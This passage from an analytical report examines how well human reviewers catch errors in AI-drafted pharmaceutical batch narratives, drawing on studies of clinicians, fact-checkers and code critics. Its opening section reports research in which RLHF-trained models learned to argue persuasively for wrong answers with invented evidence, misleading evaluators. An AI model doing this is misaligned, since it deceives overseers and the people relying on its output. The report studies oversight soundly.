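*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment that comes closer to testing the writing itself. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound right, the training can reward the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

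The researchers tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. They recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the story answers. Each person saw a story, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with experience in the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The table shows how often these evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

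| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with ratings collected for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training, but the model argued better for the wrong ones. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the error easier to spot. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable, in one case including statistics. Carelessness among the evaluators doesn't explain the result. Those judging stories earned twice as much for a correct decision and used their full three minutes both before and after training. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540).

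Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that serious bugs made the study's training unrealistic. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that scored the answers never saw the story. Neither model had much chance to learn what was true, so training could only improve persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward by getting worse at the task.

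The critique leaves little reason to believe that ordinary RLHF has the effect Wen and colleagues reported. It matters less for whether reviewers catch errors. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human evaluation, in which evaluators read real text and accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were better. That finding depends little on whether a bug taught the model to argue well.

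The story task is still a poor match for reviewing a batch narrative. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. A batch reviewer, by contrast, can read the whole batch 41 table in less than a minute.

### How well do people check anything?

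Many errors survive review even in work that no language model has touched, as statcheck's results for published psychology papers show. In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), students working alone found only about 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, even though they knew it contained errors and had no fluent prose to distract them.

Thomson and Reiter's basketball reports provide a more optimistic baseline. Since an error counted only if at least two of the three annotators marked it, their disagreements reveal roughly how many errors one person finds. If each annotator finds an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of listed errors with exactly two marks should be

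3(1 − *p*) / (3 − 2*p*)

Setting this equal to 42/184, the share for wrong numbers, gives *p* ≈ 0.91, so one careful person found roughly nine in ten wrong numbers. The same calculation for wrong words, with 27/80, gives about 0.85. These estimates are probably too high, because some errors are hard for everyone to find, and the data don't include errors that all three annotators missed.

| Who checked what | Planted or known errors found |
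|---|---|
| Annotators, wrong numbers in basketball reports | About 91% (estimate) |
| Annotators, wrong words in basketball reports | About 85% (estimate) |
| Students, spreadsheet | About 63% |
| Physicians, AI-drafted replies to patients | About 33% |

Software wrote both the basketball reports and the replies to patients, so machine authorship can't explain the difference between the annotators and the physicians. The annotators had passed a qualifying test, their only task was to find errors, and the reports they read were full of them. Biro's physicians were answering patients, and most of the drafts they read were fine. Two of the four errors were also failures to recognise an emergency, which proofreading would not reveal.

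Doctors can do well when finding errors is their only task. For *MEDEC* (2024), a test of error detection in clinical notes, two doctors read 569 notes and had to decide whether each contained a medical error and, if so, identify and correct the sentence. Both detected errors more accurately than any of the models compared, though those models are now old.

Researchers could isolate the effect of machine authorship by giving all reviewers the same drafts containing errors and telling half of them that a colleague wrote the text. None of the experiments above did this, so reviewers might have missed just as many errors in a colleague's draft, and it would be wrong to attribute the 33% to the use of AI.

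### Why do reviewers miss errors?

Biro and colleagues suggest several causes, including automation bias, fatigue and the assumption that the draft agrees with what the physician already thinks. They did not design their experiment to separate these causes. Support for each proposed cause varies a lot across the studies in this section.

| Proposed cause | Closest test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to wrong advice | Randomised trial with 44 physicians | Tested, with a clear effect |
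| Fluent or persuasive writing | Evaluators judging wrong answers before and after RLHF | Partly tested, because the content of the arguments changed too |
| Anchoring, or staying close to a starting point | Oncologists' own replies compared with edited drafts | Suggestive, without random assignment |
| Not opening the source | Deference increases when checking is harder | Suggestive, based on a correlation |
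| Rarity of errors | None | Untested |
| Time pressure | None | Untested |

Fluency is the most discussed reason reviewers might miss errors, but it has surprisingly little direct support. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. In another review, *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, the warning that fluent output encourages people to accept it too early comes from opinion pieces and surveys.

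There is better evidence that readers can't use good writing as a sign of accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which healthcare professionals compared ten replies from GPT-3.5 with ten from doctors. The model's replies scored higher for readability and empathy but did not differ significantly in accuracy. The participants recognised the model's replies 73% of the time and the doctors' replies only half the time.

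Explaining an AI system's decision does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most earlier studies measured whether a model's diagnosis was right and neglected how its explanation influenced the physician. This matters for narratives because they are explanations. "Dissolution fell after lot E-17 was introduced, which is consistent with slower disintegration of the tablet" sounds better supported than "lot E-17 caused the fall", but the table contains no evidence of slower disintegration.

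Anchoring could explain Chen and colleagues' results even if the doctors had no special trust in AI. A person editing an existing text has to find a reason for each change, rather than for each sentence as they would when writing from scratch. For example, every sentence in the model's draft for batch 41 might be true, but the draft might omit the decline since batch 38. Someone writing from the chart would probably mention the decline, because it is the chart's most obvious feature, but someone editing the draft would find no false sentence to correct.

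Biro and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention may have slipped because errors were rare, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by giving one group many faulty drafts and another group few. If they are right, reviewers at drug makers would miss a larger share of errors than reviewers did in the experiment, where 22% of the drafts were faulty. At the rate of roughly 4% estimated earlier for copying errors, a reviewer who reads four narratives a week would see a faulty one about every six weeks, and would find it hard to stay suspicious after a month of clean drafts.

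Time pressure may also make reviewers miss errors. Wen and colleagues set tight time limits but didn't vary them, so they can't say how many more errors people would have caught with an hour. The physicians in Pakistan were not rushed, with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. More time may help only if reviewers spend it on something other than rereading the draft.

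The obvious use for that time is opening the source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. One AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". A rater checked the full record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose well. The repeat blood test that could have shown worsening control had not been done.

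That sentence has the same fault as the one about lot E-17. The event was real and the dose did go up, but the cause was invented, and any doctor would find it plausible. Rereading the summary would not have exposed the error.

### Do the simulations exaggerate?

In practice, clinicians use far fewer drafts than the simulations might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts, so they were not accepting everything the AI produced. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other live trials also used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

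But a doctor may ignore a draft for reasons unrelated to errors, such as its length or because the message needs no answer. In New York, the system produced drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. The logs also don't record how carefully the professionals checked the drafts they used. And a drug maker's reviewer is less free to ignore a draft, since someone has to put an explanation in the record.

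AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note for a clinician to sign, are a closer parallel. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) cites a pilot in which 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% without edits. If the unedited notes were typical, about one in 20 of them contained a serious error, which means clinicians signed roughly eight in every 1,000 notes with a serious error still in them. The unedited notes may well have been better than average, since a good draft needs fewer edits.

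Studies of AI scribes in live use have trouble measuring what reviewers miss, because the reviewers often also count the errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for omissions, inventions and other faults. Errors the physicians didn't notice would not appear in the results.

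An independent audit avoids that problem, but its results depend on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from the same 142 consultations. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and clinicians then reviewed samples of the errors the models had not refuted. Between 28 and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on the standard. Detection rates must also depend on the standard. Reviewers who rightly ignore trivial slips will look careless if the researchers count every slip, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without a list of the errors counted. Fox and colleagues did not test how many of the errors a signing clinician would have caught.

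The participants' decisions in the simulations had no real consequences, and no one had to sign a real record. This could bias the results in either direction. Physicians might take less care with an invented patient, or they might take more care because they know that researchers are watching and no patients are waiting. There's no good way to tell which effect is larger without planting errors in real work. That would be hard to justify with patients' messages, but it is easier with a draft that the company can intercept before it becomes a record.

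### Would quality staff do better?

There are decent reasons to expect reviewers to catch these errors. The source data for batch 41 fit on a few lines next to the draft, so the reviewer can check every value in a minute or two, whereas a physician may have to search years of medical records. Quality staff also review documents for a living, and the numeric check will already have flagged most of the wrong numbers.

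That last advantage also makes the remaining work harder. The errors left over, such as unsupported causes and omissions, are much more like the missed blood clot than the misspelled drug name, and the reviewer may trust a draft more after seeing green ticks beside its numbers. The objection that doctors' tasks are unlike comparing a number with a table therefore applies to the numbers, but much less to the sentence about lot E-17.

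Experience with the product should help, as experience with mammograms helped the radiologists. A chemist who has investigated a dozen falling trends may immediately doubt the excipient explanation, which a colleague who has mainly reviewed paperwork might accept.

The earlier rough estimate was that a site that writes 200 narratives would produce eight faulty drafts a year. About one of those would get into the records if the site's reviewers were as good as the basketball annotators, and five or six would if they were no better than Biro's physicians. Both figures are compatible with what is known about quality staff, so a company that wants to rely on human review has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

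## What makes review work better, and how can one tell?

Researchers have tried several ways of helping people check a model's text, but apparently not on narratives about statistical signals. Giving people easier access to the evidence has worked best. Showing them a model's opinion of the text helps when the opinion is right, but often hurts when it is wrong.

| Measure | How it should help | Main cost |
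|---|---|---|
| Source value beside each number | The reviewer doesn't have to search the table | Software work, once |
| Own judgement before seeing the draft | The reviewer has something to compare the draft with | A few minutes per draft |
| Checklist | The reviewer looks for errors that are easy to forget | A few minutes per draft, and a habit of ticking boxes |
| Second reader | Someone else gets a chance to find the error | Twice the review time |
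| Warnings on doubtful passages | The reviewer reads those passages more closely | Less attention to everything else |
| Model-written critique | The reviewer hears of problems they hadn't considered | False alarms and misplaced trust |

### Source values beside the numbers

When a draft uses symbolic references, the software can show the reviewer where each inserted number came from. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 60 people recruited online. Each participant read four computer-written basketball reports beside the full table of statistics and decided whether the text and table agreed. In two of the reports, hovering over a number displayed the table entry behind it. The researchers put one error in about half of the reports by replacing a reference with another whose value was within two units of the correct one.

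Participants were equally good at spotting faulty reports with and without the display. They took an average of 1.98 minutes per report with it and 2.50 without it, and felt slightly more confident with it (4.63 versus 4.44 on a five-point scale).

It is odd that accuracy didn't improve, because the display could reveal errors. In one practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points, but hovering over the number showed it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Perhaps participants didn't hover over every number. The test was also small, with at most 120 judgements in each condition, so an improvement of five percentage points could have gone undetected.

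The benefit for batch 41 would be modest because its table has four rows, while the basketball data had over 600 fields per game. The display would save more time on a narrative that covers 60 batches, and it takes almost no effort to use once the software exists.

### Evidence or a verdict?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of help more thoroughly. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked online participants whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. There were ten groups of about 72 people. Nine got help from an AI fact-checker in different forms, and one worked unaided. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. The fact-checker was right on only about 60% of these sentences, while unaided people were right on 69.3%.

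The table compares several of the assisted groups with the unaided one.

| What participants saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
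| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only search results with quoted evidence raised overall accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. Participants who saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but lost that advantage on sentences where it was wrong. They had read several warnings that the AI's information could be misleading, so general disclaimers seem to offer little protection.

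The advantage of showing evidence didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and showing people the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Quality staff who have reviewed narratives for years may therefore gain less from such help than newcomers.

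For the sentence naming lot E-17 as the cause, these results favour a note such as "Source data: no completed investigation", which the reviewer can check against the file, over one such as "Probably unsupported (65 % confidence)", which mainly prompts the reviewer to agree.

### Do "verified" marks make readers careless?

Green ticks beside the numbers might make a reviewer check the unmarked claim about the cause less carefully, but no published experiment seems to have tested this.

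The DeepMind experiment comes closest to testing whether approval of one claim reduces attention to another, but it can't show this because its verdicts concerned the same sentence that people were judging. A verdict shown alone, the nearest thing to a tick, didn't make people's judgments significantly worse when it was wrong. In the basketball test, the source display raised confidence without raising accuracy, which fits the hypothesis. But every seeded error was a wrong number, so the test couldn't show whether the display made people overlook false causes.

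A simple experiment could test whether ticks beside the numbers make reviewers less likely to catch an unsupported cause. All reviewers would get drafts with correct numbers and an unsupported cause, but only half the reviewers would see the ticks. The experiment would need about 100 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. That is a lot for one site with 200 narratives a year, but an industry association could manage it.

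In the meantime, the company could also mark what the software has not checked. A label such as "Cause: not checked by software" is easy to add.

### Judging the data first

A reviewer can look at the chart and record a finding before opening the draft. For batch 41, the finding might be "Below the control limit, above the specification, falling since batch 38, cause unknown." If the draft then leaves out the decline or names a cause, the difference is easy to see. This approach is especially promising for catching omissions, because nothing in the draft points to what is missing.

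Jain and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that having people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. That research studied decisions, and its findings may not apply to editing documents. Still, oncologists who edited GPT-4's replies to patients produced content that clearly differed from what they had written unaided, which suggests that the order matters in editing too.

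At three minutes each, 200 narratives a year would take ten hours. A stronger objection is that a reviewer who has already worked out the finding could almost write the four sentences without a model. The company might reserve the procedure for signals that follow a change in materials or equipment, when people are most likely to accept a false cause. The software should also lock the reviewer's finding before it shows the draft, or people will read the draft first and then fill in the form.

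### Checklists

A checklist reminds the reviewer of kinds of error that the text doesn't bring to mind. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built one for language-model answers about scientific papers. Three experienced scientists and their collaborators examined 68 answers and sorted the errors into 20 patterns, such as invented technical terms, missing references and findings credited to the wrong paper. Ten other scientists then questioned a model about papers they had written. They first judged the answers without a list, then went through a structured list of possible errors.

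The list appeared to help the scientists find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Two scientists mentioned missing references unprompted, and three did so while using the list. They were checking statements about their own work, so even knowing the source well doesn't ensure that a reviewer will think of every kind of error.

The evidence is weak, however, because the study had no control group. All ten used the list on their second look, and a second look without a list might also have turned up new errors.

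Some faults in the study would be hard to catch by checking facts one at a time. One scientist asked how a certain optical component is made and got a mostly true description of its properties and uses instead. A batch narrative could similarly describe four results correctly without saying that the last one set off an alarm. The checklist therefore needs a question about the whole text, such as "Does the narrative say why the signal occurred, or state that the cause is unknown?"

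The wording of the questions probably matters too. A reviewer can answer "Is the cause supported?" with one click, but has to look for the investigation when the form says "Enter the number of the investigation that establishes the cause, or write 'none'." Five such questions might add three or four minutes to a review. Thirty would take much longer, and reviewers might well start clicking through them.

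### A second reader

If one reader catches 40% of errors and a second catches 40% independently, together they catch 64%, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the errors escape both. In practice, some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and half hard, and each reader catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each still catches 40% on average, but the pair catches only 55%.

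Extra readers improve accuracy, but in the DeepMind experiment the gain from adding four or five was fairly small. Individual participants judged 75.1% of the sentences in the full set correctly, while the majority verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 people, was correct 80.6% of the time.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a more discouraging figure for chatbot answers that one paid reviewer had rated "flawless". A second reviewer, working without assistance, rated only 6% of them about as low as reviewers rated answers in which a model's critique had exposed a serious problem. The figure doesn't show whether few of the answers had serious problems or the second reviewer missed many of the problems the first had missed.

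A second reader would add another 67 hours a year at a site with 200 narratives. To get the full benefit, the second reader should work without seeing the first one's decision. It also helps if the two readers know different things, as a chemist and a member of the quality unit do.

### Warnings on doubtful passages

Software can highlight passages that may be wrong, so that the reviewer reads them more carefully. But it tends to miss the kinds of error that the reviewer most needs help with.

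*SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares passages marked by detectors with passages that people labelled as unsupported. The detectors completely missed 2,524 of the labelled passages. Of these misses, 64% were mistakes by the human labellers, so the detectors were better than their scores suggested. Most of the rest were overgeneralisations (14%), unsupported details (11%) and misattributions (7%). GPT-5.4 sorted the misses into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

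The detectors also drew imprecise boundaries around faulty passages. When they marked too much, they went an average of 23 words beyond the passage, and when they marked too little, they fell 31 words short. The careful narrative for batch 41 has only about 50 words, so 23 extra words would take up nearly half of it, and the highlight would give the reviewer little guidance.

The greater risk is that reviewers stop reading the text that isn't highlighted. Highlighting based on the model's uncertainty could then lead them to miss errors. In the drug-safety narratives translated from Japanese, that uncertainty was on average higher in the accurate narratives than in the inaccurate ones. A fixed rule that highlights every statement about a cause would be cruder than a learned detector but more useful for batch 41, because it doesn't depend on how plausible the statement sounds.

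### Model-written critiques

A critique goes further than a highlight, because it explains what might be wrong. In the best-known experiment, published in 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers had deliberately inserted bugs into much of this code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

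The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. When a person edited its comments before submitting them, the person and critic together found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. People mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. That division of labour would suit a drug maker, as long as reviewers also look for problems the critic hasn't mentioned.

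OpenAI also ran the critic on chatbot answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem and a person reread the answer with the critique at hand, the person found a serious fault in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for a second reader without a critique. This comparison favors the critic because only the 24% figure is limited to answers the critic had flagged. The result shows that a critic is good at choosing which answers to reread, but it is weaker evidence of how much the text of the critique helps.

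*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answer more than half the time.

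A critic that suggested "excipient lot or worn tablet press" could therefore be helpful if either was to blame, but of little use if the laboratory instrument was drifting. It is safer to ask the critic for points the reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer can confirm "The draft does not mention that batches 39 and 40 also fell" in ten seconds. Checking "The most likely cause is the tablet press" requires an investigation, and a busy reviewer may believe it without one.

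Companies can also train reviewers to stay sceptical of convincing text, as Hubmayr recommends in *What You're Not Told by AI*, a blog post for the drug-engineering society ISPE. The advice is sensible, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had received similar training, and the model's errors still lowered their scores.

### What does editing a draft cost?

These measures take time, and saving time is the main reason for using a model. A Dartmouth study of replies to patients suggests that the saving can be smaller than it looks.

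Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing needed to turn a model's draft into the reply a clinician would have written. A judging model searched the draft for the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply. Sentences without a match counted as additions, and leftover text in the draft counted as deletions. The researchers combined the two into one score, which they interpret as the share of editing the draft would save.

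Drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models tested, contained 43% of what the clinicians wanted to say, but only 20% of the draft text matched anything in their replies. The combined score was 0.26, meaning that the drafts saved about a quarter of the edits. A small open model trained on the hospital's messages did about as well. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have saved 24% of the edits. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than errors by the model.

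Some edits mattered a great deal. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft included a suggestion that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. About 2% of drafts from models without special adaptation included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies.

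The 26% is an estimate of editing, not time. It treats adding a sentence and deleting one as equal work, although deleting is usually quicker, and it leaves out the time spent reading and checking the draft. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message might take longer than writing it. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30%. The team has left measuring actual editing time to later work.

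The estimate also assumes that clinicians would keep editing until the text matched what they would have written unaided, which the oncologists in the earlier simulation didn't do. Accepting the draft's content can save a reviewer a lot of time, but it also leaves the draft's omissions in place.

Batch narratives should need less editing than replies to patients, because the facts are fixed and two competent authors would write similar sentences. Checking takes more time than editing. If a draft saves ten minutes of writing per narrative, a site that produces 200 narratives a year saves 33 hours, but a second reader who spends 20 minutes on each would take twice that. A site that needs two readers only because a model wrote the text would therefore save time by writing it by hand. With a checklist that adds four minutes instead, the site would still save six minutes per narrative.

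### How many errors reach the record?

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain one error each. The numeric check catches 60% of the errors, and the reviewer catches 40% of those that are left. If the company corrects everything they catch, the number of errors that reach the record is

1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = 12

If the reviewer catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the number rises to 16.

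| | Reviewer catches 40 % | Reviewer catches 20 % |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by the numeric check | 30 | 30 |
| Left for the reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 8 | 4 |
| Errors in the record | 12 | 16 |

It is tempting to measure the two catch rates separately and multiply, but they are not independent. The numeric check removes errors that people also find relatively easy and leaves the difficult ones. Suppose the 50 errors consist of 30 wrong numbers and 20 false causes or omissions:

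| | Wrong numbers | Causes and omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Caught by a reviewer working alone | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Caught by the numeric check | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Caught by the same reviewer after the check | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Without the check, this reviewer catches 20 of 50 errors, or 40%. After the check has removed the wrong numbers, the same reviewer catches 4 of the remaining 20, or 20%. The reviewer is as careful as before, but 16 errors reach the record instead of the 12 that the company would have predicted from the separate rates.

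Changes in the reviewer's behaviour could make the result better or worse. Ticks beside the numbers might make the reviewer less attentive, but a reviewer who no longer has to compare digits also has more time to think about causes.

Some errors can also be hard for both software and people to detect. On sentences where DeepMind's fact-checker was uncertain, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 87.7% on the full set. The accuracy of unaided people's majority verdict fell from 80.6% to 71.3% on the same sentences. In the worst case, such as a typing error in the source table, both the software and the people miss the error.

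The company should therefore measure its reviewers with the numeric check switched on, using drafts in the form in which they normally arrive.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Draft Annex 22 would require companies to monitor the consistency of reviewers in some cases, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A test could work like this:

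1. Software copies a real draft and inserts one error. For example, it replaces "The data do not establish the cause" with "Lot E-17 caused the fall".
2. The copy goes into the reviewer's normal queue. Reviewers know that the company runs such tests, but not which drafts belong to them.
3. The reviewer records a disposition.
4. The software blocks the copy from the batch records, stores the result in a separate test file and tells the reviewer about the error.
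5. A different person reviews the original draft for the actual record.

The fourth step is the most important, because a failure there would put a deliberate falsehood into a regulated record. The company should test the block thoroughly and have the quality unit approve the procedure. A separate training system with old batches is safer, but reviewers using it know they are being tested and may try harder than usual.

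The choice of test errors affects the result. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs inserted by people were more serious and harder to spot than bugs that the model had produced naturally and a reviewer had already caught. Errors from a company's own correction log tend to be easier to find than typical errors, because somebody has already found them, while deliberately subtle errors tend to be harder. A test can reasonably mix the two kinds and report results separately for wrong numbers, wrong causes and omissions.

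The test must also include sound drafts. A reviewer who rejected everything would find every seeded error and be useless.

### How certain is the result?

If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The reviewer may be very good or may miss half of all errors. A reviewer who catches half of all errors on average would still find 14 or more of 20 about 6% of the time.

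| Seeded errors found | Catch rate | 95 % confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20 % | 1 to 72 % |
| 14 of 20 | 70 % | 46 to 88 % |
| 70 of 100 | 70 % | 60 to 79 % |

The first row shows why one reviewer's results are hard to interpret when broken down by type of error. If five of the 20 seeded errors were false causes and the reviewer found one, the reviewer's true detection rate for false causes would still be very uncertain.

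Comparisons between people have the same problem. A colleague who finds 10 of 20 may be as good as the reviewer who finds 14, because differences of that size often arise by chance. With 200 narratives a year, a site can't give every reviewer 100 seeded drafts, so it should pool the results and use them to judge the review process. It could then see, for example, that the group rarely notices omissions, and add a question to the checklist.

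### Edits, time and re-review

A company can collect other indicators without planting anything, but they are harder to interpret.

Edit and rejection rates can be read directly from the software's log. If the share of corrected drafts falls from 10% to 1% over six months, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Seeded errors can show which happened. A high edit rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careful either, as the patient-message experiment showed. It helps to count changes of fact separately from changes of style.

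Review time is useful mainly when it is very short. Nobody can open the laboratory result, compare two limits and look for an investigation in 20 seconds, so a batch of 20-second approvals is a reason to talk to the reviewer. Longer times are weak evidence of careful review. The timer may have run while the reviewer was at lunch, and the programmers in OpenAI's experiment spent most of an hour on each piece of code and still missed many bugs. Faster review isn't necessarily worse, since the source display in the basketball test saved a fifth of the time with no measurable loss of accuracy.

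Of these methods, only a random re-review of accepted narratives looks for natural errors in finished records. Such errors are rare, so a small sample can easily miss them. With 12 errors in 1,000 records, a sample of 50 contains 0.6 errors on average. If the second reviewer catches 40% of them, the re-review has about a 79% chance of finding nothing. A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that the company has no problem. Sampling more heavily from narratives that name a cause would find more errors for the same effort, but the company could no longer treat the sample's error rate as the rate for all its records.

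### Errors that appear only in aggregate

Some errors are almost impossible to spot in a single document. Sachin Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online an AI tool that rated some of a packaging site's deviations too low, though each classification looked reasonable to the quality team. The fault emerged only when a periodic review compared a few months of results. The client then changed its procedures to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

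This is one consultant's report about an unnamed client, with no figures for how many classifications were wrong. But the mechanism is plausible, and reviewers would miss it in individual reviews. If 10% of deviations at a typical site are high-risk, ten in a row would include no high-risk ones about 35% of the time by chance, so a reviewer would have no reason to be suspicious. Forty in a row would include none only about 1.5% of the time.

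A company that drafts narratives with a model can look for the same kind of pattern by counting the causes its drafts propose, by product, site and model version. If 12 of the last 15 drafts about falling dissolution attribute it to a new excipient lot, but completed investigations have confirmed that cause in only two of those 12 cases, the model probably proposes it too often. The company could also plot the monthly share of drafts that name a cause on a control chart, with limits set from a period when people checked every draft carefully. A point outside those limits would be a reason to examine the model, the prompt or the source data before anyone signs the next narrative.
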